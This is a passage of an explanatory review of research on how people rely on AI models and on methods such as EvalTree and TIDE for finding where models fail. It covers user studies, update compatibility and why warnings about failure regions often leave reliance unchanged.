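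Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions of people's beliefs to evaluate eight models. GPT-4 matched people's beliefs best for users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong. For users who want to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

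That conclusion rests on a difference of 1.3 points in a sample of 500 question pairs. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that people would give each of the eight models, large or small, a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering those questions. So the clearer problem is that people expect too much of every model on the questions it gets wrong. These figures are also predictions of what people would believe after a single earlier answer, and nobody in the survey knew which model they were judging.

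### An economic model of uneven reliability

Gans, an economist, studies what uneven reliability does to the decision to use an AI. His basic model makes three main assumptions.

- Tasks lie along a line. Neighboring tasks have similar answers, but the answers drift apart unpredictably with distance.
- The AI knows the right answer at randomly scattered points and fills the gaps by drawing a straight line between the two nearest ones. At a distance *a* from one known point and *b* from the other, its expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them.
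- Users know how good the AI is on average, but not where the known points are.

Gans finds that users run into an AI's weak areas more often than a count of those areas would suggest. He compares the AI to a bridge with equal numbers of safe 2-meter spans and dangerous 8-meter ones. The average span is 5 meters long. But someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span length, weighted by distance walked, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. When the known points are scattered randomly, the average error in use is twice what the average gap between them would imply.

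A better AI has more known points, with shorter gaps between them. But if the gaps shrink to 1 and 4 meters, the walker still covers 80% of the distance in the longer ones. So average scores can rise while the AI remains just as uneven in relative terms.

In the model, a user who can't tell the spans apart has to accept or refuse the whole bridge. If she can tolerate an average gap of up to 6 meters, she will refuse it, even though some spans are safe. A user who can see the gaps crosses only the safe spans and always gains something. Knowing where the AI fails is most valuable when the AI isn't yet good enough to use without that knowledge. Once it is, each further improvement makes the knowledge less valuable.

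Gans also models how users learn an AI's weak spots by testing it. Learning is quick in a narrow job with fixed templates and slow when tasks can differ in many independent ways. His theorem guarantees a minimum rate at which uncertainty falls if the user always tests the task she is least sure about. He calls this a "speed limit on mastery", but the theorem doesn't rule out faster learning with a better choice of tests.

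The model isn't based on data, and real tasks don't lie on a line, but it explains why a user may find an AI less reliable than its benchmark scores suggest, even if the scores are accurate.

### EvalTree: a tree of abilities

Before anyone can warn users about a model's weaknesses, someone has to find them. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of the same name that starts with a benchmark and a record of which items a model got right. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, for example, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships. EvalTree finds such groups of problems in four steps.

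1. **Label each item.** A language model reads each test item and describes the ability it requires, without mentioning the item's specific content.
2. **Embed the labels.** Another model turns each label into an embedding. Two word problems about trains can end up far apart if one requires fractions and the other requires geometry.
3. **Build the tree.** K-means divides all the items into clusters, trying several numbers of clusters and keeping the one that separates them best. It then divides each cluster in the same way, until every item is on its own.
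4. **Name the branches.** Starting from the bottom, a language model summarizes the labels within each branch in one description.

These steps don't use the model's errors, so each branch contains both right and wrong answers, unlike the misleading cluster of zebra photographs.

The developer then chooses an accuracy threshold, such as 60%. Starting from the top, the program uses a statistical test to check whether the model's accuracy on a branch is reliably below the threshold. It reports the branch only if all the sufficiently large branches directly beneath it are also reliably below the threshold. Otherwise, it moves down and checks those.

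Suppose a model solves 90 of 200 algebra problems (45%). It solves 68 of the 80 problems on basic operations (85%) but only 22 of the 120 on abstract algebra (18%). A warning about algebra in general would make users doubt the model's answers on basic operations, which are usually right, so the program reports only abstract algebra as a weakness.

EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of branches it tests, so a few of the reported weaknesses may be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues suggest allowing for this when choosing the threshold. Checking each weakness on new items, as JANUS does, would be safer.

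The researchers compared EvalTree with two older methods, TextDiff and QualEval, on MATH and on 10,000 real chatbot conversations. On items kept aside for testing, models consistently did worst on the weaknesses EvalTree had found. They also simulated results with ten planted weaknesses, and for most list lengths, EvalTree's list matched the planted weaknesses better than the best list from either older method. To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff used about 20 times as much paid language-model processing as EvalTree, and QualEval used about 8 times as much.

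Zeng and colleagues also used EvalTree to guide training. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on extra math problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had identified, its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as when they used the same number of general math problems.

When open-ended tasks have no answer key, a list of weaknesses depends on who judges the answers. Another test used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low on a branch about "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication". Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer weaker models that complied over models that refused. A developer who copied the branch's name into a warning would have told users that GPT-4 was bad at ethical communication.

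### What TIDE changes

EvalTree groups questions by the abilities they seem to require, but a model may do equally well on two different abilities, or very unevenly within one. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the models' results to decide how to divide the questions.

1. A language model reads the questions and their correct answers, but not the answers of the models under test. It proposes several ways to divide the questions into two to five groups, such as by subject, solution strategy or complexity.
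2. A language model sorts every question into a group under each proposal.
3. The program scores the proposals against the test results and keeps the best one.
4. The program repeats these steps within each group until the groups are too small or no division helps enough.

The score of a proposed division is

*G* = *α* · (reduction in variation within each model's results) + (1 − *α*) · (increase in the differences between models),

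where *α* sets the balance between the two parts. If a model gets a share *p* of a group right, the variation in its results is *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, so the variation is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing the questions by subject gives two groups of 50, and the model gets 80% right in each. The variation is still 0.16, so nothing is gained. Dividing them by the number of steps gives one group with 100% right and another with 60%. The variation is now 0 in one group and 0.24 in the other, or 0.12 on average, so the gain is 0.04. TIDE would divide the questions by steps. It also lowers the score of divisions that create very small groups.

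Part of TIDE's score rewards differences between models, which helps a developer who is choosing among several. A user who has only one model also needs to know about the questions that every model gets wrong. When TIDE evaluates a single model, the score does not include the part that rewards differences.

Chen and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four benchmarks. They took 3,000 questions from each benchmark, built the trees with half and kept the other half for testing. The table averages the results over the five models. The "drop" is a model's overall accuracy minus its accuracy on its weak groups. "Agreement" is the correlation between the rankings of the weak groups in the two halves, where 1 means the order was the same.

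| Benchmark | Drop, EvalTree | Drop, TIDE | Agreement, EvalTree | Agreement, TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 6.5 points | 5.2 points | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) | 14.4 points | 24.8 points | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| DROP (counting and calculating from a text) | 1.2 points | 6.8 points | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 1.6 points | 14.8 points | 0.40 | 0.87 |

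TIDE's rankings held up much better on new questions than the other methods' rankings did, and its weak groups were weaker on three of the four benchmarks. However, TIDE's designers ran the comparison themselves, as the designers of the earlier image methods did. Much of TIDE's average drop on BBQ comes from one model, which dropped 37.9 points. Without that model, the average would be 9.0. Eight of TIDE's 20 correlations are exactly 0.80 or 1.00, which suggests that some of them compare only a few groups.

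The most informative test was to choose among the proposed divisions at random. This reduced the drop from 13.6 points to 1.5, so most of TIDE's advantage comes from using the models' results to choose. Groups found to be weak on MMLU also tended to be weak on MMLU-Pro, and vice versa, by 1.6 to 11.7 points. The two benchmarks are closely related, so this is little evidence about entirely different uses.

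TIDE can also compare models with similar average scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.2% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 85.2%. Claude led by 81.0% to 61.9% on questions about anatomical structures, while GPT-5.4 led by 88.9% to 77.8% on contract law. These groups of questions were probably very small. The anatomy scores would fit 17 and 13 right answers out of 21, and the law scores would fit 16 and 14 out of 18, a two-question difference that is too small to justify choosing a model for legal work.

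### From developers' tools to users' lessons

Neither paper reports an experiment on users' decisions. Zeng and colleagues say that lists of weaknesses can help users as well as developers, but they tested only whether EvalTree finds weaknesses and whether developers can use them to improve a model. Chen and colleagues tested TIDE only on benchmark results.

Before a developer's list could be used to teach users, a designer would have to pick a few branches and test their descriptions on users. The full name of the misleading Chatbot Arena branch begins with "Facilitating" and ends with "across diverse and sensitive contexts", and few users could tell which of their requests belong there. Users may also apply a clear description to cases it doesn't cover, as happened with the moral-scenario questions in the experiment by Stringham and colleagues.

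The benchmarks also differ from how many people use language models. Chen and colleagues tested TIDE only on single English questions that a program could grade, not on longer conversations, open-ended writing or agents, which carry out tasks with many steps.

### The consultants' experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when people have general training but no specific description of where an AI fails. In this field experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic work tasks in 2023. The researchers call the limit of an AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because an AI can succeed at one task and fail at another that seems equally hard to people.

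About half of the consultants developed a new shoe, a task well within GPT-4's abilities. The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The figures in a spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but notes from interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer. The researchers had tested the task beforehand to make sure that GPT-4 would get it wrong without considerable guidance.

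In each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after training. The training consisted of videos and documents about using GPT-4 effectively. The table shows the results for the brand task. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was.

| Brand task | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
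|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Quality of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

People with GPT-4 were clearly less likely to find the right answer than people without it, and the trained group did worst. That group also wrote the most persuasive recommendations, so a manager who judged the work by how well it read would not have noticed the errors. On the shoe task, the training slightly raised average quality, from 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10.

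The evidence that the training itself did harm is weaker. The two groups with GPT-4 differed by 10.6 points (p = 0.08), and the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 22 points. The evidence also comes from a single task, a limitation that Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out.

In its report on the experiment, BCG says that the training covered the technology's limitations as well as tips on writing prompts, and calls the result puzzling. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, mentions participants who had been warned that the tool might give wrong answers. Such a warning is more like a disclaimer than a behavior description such as "GPT-4 tends to overlook interview notes that contradict a spreadsheet". The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt general training, but it didn't test whether a specific description would have helped.

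Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that people seem to learn how best to use these systems through trial and error and from one another online. They also write that developers give no guidance, which is an overstatement because developers publish prompting guides and documents with test results. But an overall benchmark score wouldn't have helped the consultants foresee the trouble with the brand task.

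### Why descriptions expire

The journal published the consultants' experiment in March 2026, almost three years after the researchers ran it. By then GPT-4 was long out of date, and so was the experiment's description of what AI can't do. A current model may well solve the brand task without help, but the experiment is still useful as evidence about people.

An update can also bring new weaknesses. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with its successor GPT-5.4 on the DROP benchmark. The models' overall accuracy differed by only 0.7 points, but GPT-5.4 was better at finding people and places in a text and 41.2 points worse at calculating with large numbers. A gap of that size could come from a difference of seven questions in a group of 17, and it was the largest among many groups, so it probably exaggerates the real difference. Still, a user who had learned to trust GPT-5.2 with large numbers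 would have had good reason to check whether GPT-5.4 was as reliable.

The 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues on backward compatibility measures this problem by calculating the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version was right on 80 of 100 cases, and the new one is right on 85 but fails on 10 that the old one got right. Its compatibility is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, although its accuracy has risen. In tests on three high-stakes tasks, standard training methods didn't produce compatible updates. The researchers proposed penalizing new errors more heavily during training, which a developer can do but a user can't.

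Gans considers the opposite case, in which an update never makes the AI worse at anything. Following old warnings is then safe but can be wasteful, because a user who has learned to avoid a certain kind of task won't find out that the new version can do it, and so won't benefit, until she tries again. The comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 suggests that real updates do sometimes make an AI worse at some tasks. Outdated information can therefore cause underreliance if it is a warning or overreliance if it is reassurance.

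Developers now release new models every few months, and sometimes only weeks apart. Part of updating the descriptions is easy to repeat. EvalTree's tree depends only on the questions, and Chen and colleagues say a TIDE tree can also be reused for other models. A team would have to run the new model on all the questions, grade the answers and recalculate the accuracy of every branch.

However, a fixed set of questions reveals fewer weaknesses as models improve. A model that gets 95% of 3,000 questions right makes only 150 errors, and these may be scattered over dozens of branches. The team then needs harder questions with reliable answers, and enough of them for each kind of task. If a model is 70% accurate on one kind, a sample of 20 questions measures this to within about 20 percentage points, and a sample of 100 to within about 9. Testing thirty kinds of task with 100 questions each would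 take 3,000 questions, plus any the team sets aside to check whether the weaknesses it finds are due to chance.

The team also has to rewrite the descriptions, test whether people understand them and reach everyone who learned the old ones. Programs can't do most of this, and it may take longer than the model stays in use. At a minimum, each description should give the model version it applies to and the date of the test, and an app that switches models should tell its users.

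## Why knowing where an AI fails often does not change reliance

A user can have a correct, up-to-date description of where an AI fails and still make the same decisions as before. For the description to help, she has to remember it, recognize that the case in front of her fits it, doubt the AI's answer, act on the doubt, and have a better answer available. If any of these is missing, the description does not help on that case.

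### What the missed steps cost

In the 100-case example, a user who answers all 20 cases in the failure region herself gains 6 right answers. A more realistic user gains much less. (The rates below are invented for illustration.) Suppose she recognizes 12 of the 20 cases and answers half of those herself. She gains an average of 0.3 right answers on each of these 6 cases, or 1.8 in total. She also mistakes 8 of the 80 ordinary cases for risky ones and answers half of those herself. She loses an average of 0.2 right answers on each of these 4 cases, or 0.8 in total, which leaves a net gain of 1.0.

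| User | Cases she takes over in the region | Ordinary cases she takes over | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes 60%, acts on half of her doubts | 6 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Recognizes 60%, acts on every doubt | 12 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Recognizes 90%, acts on half of her doubts | 9 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Recognizes 90%, acts on every doubt | 18 | 8 | 3.8 |
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 6.0 |

Acting on every doubt helps here because 12 of her 20 doubts are about cases in the failure region. If fewer than 8 were, acting on more doubts would lower her score. If she were only 40% accurate in that region, like the AI, she would gain nothing by taking over cases there. The 4 ordinary cases she took over by mistake would then leave her with 79.2 right answers, slightly fewer than if she had always followed the AI.

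A gain of 1 point is also far too small for most of the studies described so far to detect.

### Remembering the pattern and recognizing the case

Most of these experiments tested people right after the lesson, so they provide little evidence about forgetting over weeks, an obvious explanation for why reliance doesn't change. Forgetting can hardly have been the problem in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, because the rules that workers had written stayed on screen during the test. When workers taught with the greedy method had written accurate rules, the AI scored 53 on the questions they left to it, compared with about 47 if they had picked those questions at random. The simulated AI's errors were so regular that following the rules exactly should have brought its score close to 100 on the topics they covered.

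These workers couldn't see the AI's answer before they decided, so a persuasive answer can't have misled them either. The scores don't show whether they failed to notice which rule applied or noticed and let the AI answer anyway.

A designer can take over both steps by displaying the right description next to each case. Cabrera and colleagues did this, but it didn't make people significantly more accurate overall than seeing only the AI's answers did.

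Without such a display, users have to match cases to descriptions themselves, and they can make mistakes, as when people apparently applied a lesson about sociology to moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues list better ways of matching as a goal for future research. IntegrAI's recommendations already matched cases to descriptions automatically, but the descriptions were often too vague to help.

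### Skepticism, verification and reliance

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish skepticism, verification and reliance, which studies often conflate. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, and people can attempt it and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision.

Any of these can occur without the others. A customer may suspect that an airline's chatbot is wrong about refunds and book the flight anyway. She may look up the policy and misread it. Or she may ignore the chatbot without checking, even if it was right.

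The reviewers also describe two sources of skepticism. A user may doubt an answer because of what it says, for example when it contradicts something they know, or because it contains a kind of content they know to be error-prone, such as citations or medical advice. Teaching people about failure regions is meant to produce the second kind of skepticism, which should work even when the answer looks plausible.

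The reviewers classified all 18 studies they covered as examining reliance, but only 6 as examining verification, 2 as examining skepticism, and none as examining all three. When reliance stays the same in such a study, nobody can tell whether people had no doubts, had doubts but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

### Doubting the right answers

To benefit from a description, a user has to doubt some answers more than others. In several experiments, people instead became either more willing or less willing to follow the AI in general.

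In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants first watched the AI tool attempt ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on each of a series of new diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.16). Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did, but the bids differed little.

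Even the response to the number of errors was weak. A tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth up to 45 cents per attempt here, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents. Bids fell by about 6 cents instead of 20. (Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so its record wasn't the only thing that mattered.)

The researchers compared average bids, so the experiment doesn't show that people missed the pattern in the errors. Someone who understood that the tool fails on simple diagrams would bid less for those and more for complex ones, which could leave their average bid unchanged. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which some patterns are harder to notice and some participants are told the pattern. That study would come much closer to testing whether teaching changes reliance.

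Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separated people's general willingness to follow an AI from their ability to tell good advice from bad. In their preregistered experiment, 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 advised them, using photographs and technical specifications, and was right about 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, two extra verdicts (one based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone), or all of these.

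| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 65% | 67% |

People in the last row were about 10 percentage points more likely than those in the first to follow right advice, and about 8 points more likely to follow wrong advice. Accuracy rose mainly because people followed the AI more and it was right three times out of four. Someone who always followed it would have scored 75%, more than any of the four groups. The accuracy gain from explanations was statistically significant, but the gain from separate verdicts was not.

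Showing people the separate verdicts changed almost nothing when the verdicts conflicted, but when they agreed, it reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25%. Participants seem to have taken agreement as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in both.

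Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what a conflict means for the AI's reliability. This explanation would be a behavior description, such as "when the photographs and the specifications point to different prices, this AI is right only half the time". The description would help only if it were true of the AI, and it wasn't true of the AI in the experiment.

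### When an answer removes doubt

People can also lose doubts they would otherwise have, simply because an AI offers an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that a language model called Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong. Only some participants had access to its answers. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining.

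The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (AI answer always shown) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the experiments that measured accuracy, people with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. Some people using the AI must have given wrong answers where they would otherwise have answered correctly or said "I don't know". In the second experiment, which also measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

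Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the AI was nearly always wrong. But nobody had told the participants that, and most people have seen chatbots answer trivia questions correctly. With money at stake in the second experiment, people with the AI had an average confidence of 74. If that means a 74% chance of being right, they could expect to make money by answering, since the break-even chance was 50%. Instead they lost about 6.4 cents per question, compared with 1.3 cents for people without the AI. So the main failure was overconfidence, and their decisions followed from what they believed.

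Putting money at stake partly fixed this. In the second experiment, people asked for the AI's answer less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4), and the share of right answers among people with the AI rose from 10% to 17%. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in the other two experiments. People can evidently be more careful when mistakes cost them money, but 10 cents was not enough to make them say "I don't know" as often as before.

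The experiments used only questions about films and included no lesson about where the AI fails, and nobody has yet repeated them with an AI that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether such a lesson would make people more willing to say "I don't know". The experiments suggest that it would have to compete with a ready answer each time. It would also have to compete with users' own experience of the AI, which may affect their trust more than what they read beforehand.

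### From doubt to action

Some people suspect that an answer is wrong and use it anyway. Blanchard and colleagues summarize an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarized articles and planned trips with a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who overrelied most tended to copy whole paragraphs and read the task carelessly. They also hesitated over false information and then accepted it.

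Some users never check the AI's answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people researched products with either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. Those with the AI tool tended to accept the first answer, even on hard tasks where the tool's accuracy was low.

Padmakumar and colleagues asked developers why they had relied on AI tools. In 4 of 7 survey responses from the group that had relied on them heavily and remembered little of the finished code, developers said they knew how to do the work alone but used the tool out of habit or to save time. In interviews, users from this group described asking for a "typical" version of a feature and not checking what they got. These are only a few people, but they had the skill to do better, so a lesson about the tool's weaknesses might not have changed their reliance much.

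Even professionals with a duty to check AI output sometimes don't. As of May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 court cases involving material invented by AI, and courts in several countries have penalized lawyers for citing cases that don't exist. Blanchard and colleagues take this as a sign that awareness may not be enough when checking is optional or burdensome. But we can't tell from the count how many of the people involved knew that AI can invent material.

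Making answers easier to check seems to help. According to the same review, a large experiment by Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. A description of a failure region could therefore include a quick way to check, such as "this model often invents page numbers, so open the linked document". Users then don't have to work out for themselves how to check an answer they doubt.

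Another approach is to slow people down so that they think before accepting an AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this: showing the AI's answer only on request, asking people for their own answer first, and making them wait for the AI's. This approach reduced overreliance in their study but took more effort. Showing answers only on request didn't help much in the film experiments, where people asked for the AI's answer to most of the questions. Asking users for their own answer first may work better for people who have learned an AI's failure patterns, because they can decide whether a case is risky before they see a convincing answer.

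### Having a better answer

Doubting an AI, even with good reason, improves a decision only if it leads to a better answer. People who knew that an AI was probably wrong about a fake review still didn't correct it, but people who could tell two woodpeckers apart did correct the AI's mistakes about them. Stringham and colleagues call it an open challenge to guide users who realize they shouldn't use a language model but can't do the task themselves.

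The user also has to judge whether her own answer is better than the AI's, and people are often wrong about their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people two sets of six difficult logic questions. Participants answered each question alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right on four questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many they had got right. The table groups them by how their estimate for the first set compared with their score.

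| Estimate | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 32% | 45% |
| Correct | 53% | 61% |
| Too low | 50% | 72% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI. This is plausible, and if so, teaching people only about an AI's failures could make underreliance worse. But part of the pattern follows from how the groups were formed. Someone who rejects good advice gets fewer questions right, so if her estimate of her score stays the same, she is more likely to end up in the group whose estimates were too high. Rejecting advice could therefore have put people in that group, rather than overconfidence causing them to reject it.

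Between the two sets, about half of the participants took a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their errors. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the questions, so they could also see that it made mistakes. Among people who had misjudged their scores, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overrated themselves, which wasn't a significant change, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underrated themselves.

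The researchers suggest that people in the second group discovered they were better than they had thought and began to feel superior to the AI. That may have happened, but chance could also explain much of the fall. People who score unusually well on six questions are likely to have underestimated their score and are also likely to do less well on the next six, with or without a tutorial. Across all participants, the tutorial did not significantly change performance on the second set. A safer conclusion is that a lesson should also cover the user's own accuracy on each kind of case.

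When neither the user nor the AI is accurate enough, a user who has been warned can pass the case to someone else. In the 100-case example, a colleague who was 80% accurate in the failure region would answer 16 of its 20 cases correctly, compared with 14 for the user and 8 for the AI. Where a wrong answer is worse than none, the user can also leave the question open, as people in the film experiments could.

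### When continued reliance is reasonable

A user who keeps relying on an AI in its weak areas may already know about those weaknesses. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who trusted their teaching assistants more than AI but consulted AI more often. One student said of AI, "It's terrible at math", but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Another knew that AI makes mistakes but could use it in private without being judged. More help at night, or help that felt less embarrassing to ask for, might have changed these students' behavior more than a lesson on AI's weaknesses.

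A user may also keep relying on the AI to save time. Suppose the user in the 100-case example needs ten more minutes to answer a case herself than to accept the AI's answer. Answering every case in the failure region herself then takes 200 extra minutes and brings 6 more right answers, or about 33 minutes for each. That is little time to spend on a correct medical diagnosis but a lot to spend on a correct practice exercise. A user who learns the failure region and decides that the extra accuracy isn't worth the time has used the lesson, even though her reliance looks the same as before.

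This reading doesn't explain all of the evidence. People who accepted wrong labels for the woodpeckers had a better answer available. In the film experiments, declining to answer took no extra time and would have saved many participants money. Relying on the AI is also only as reasonable as the beliefs behind it, and those participants greatly overestimated their chance of being right. In other cases the mistake harms someone else, as when a lawyer saves time by skipping a check and puts her client at risk.

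Researchers would have to record more than the final decision to tell whether a participant made a reasonable choice or the lesson failed. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring skepticism, verification and reliance separately, and distinguishing attempted checks from successful checks. Researchers could also ask participants what they would have answered without the AI, and how long that would have taken, to see whether they had a better option.
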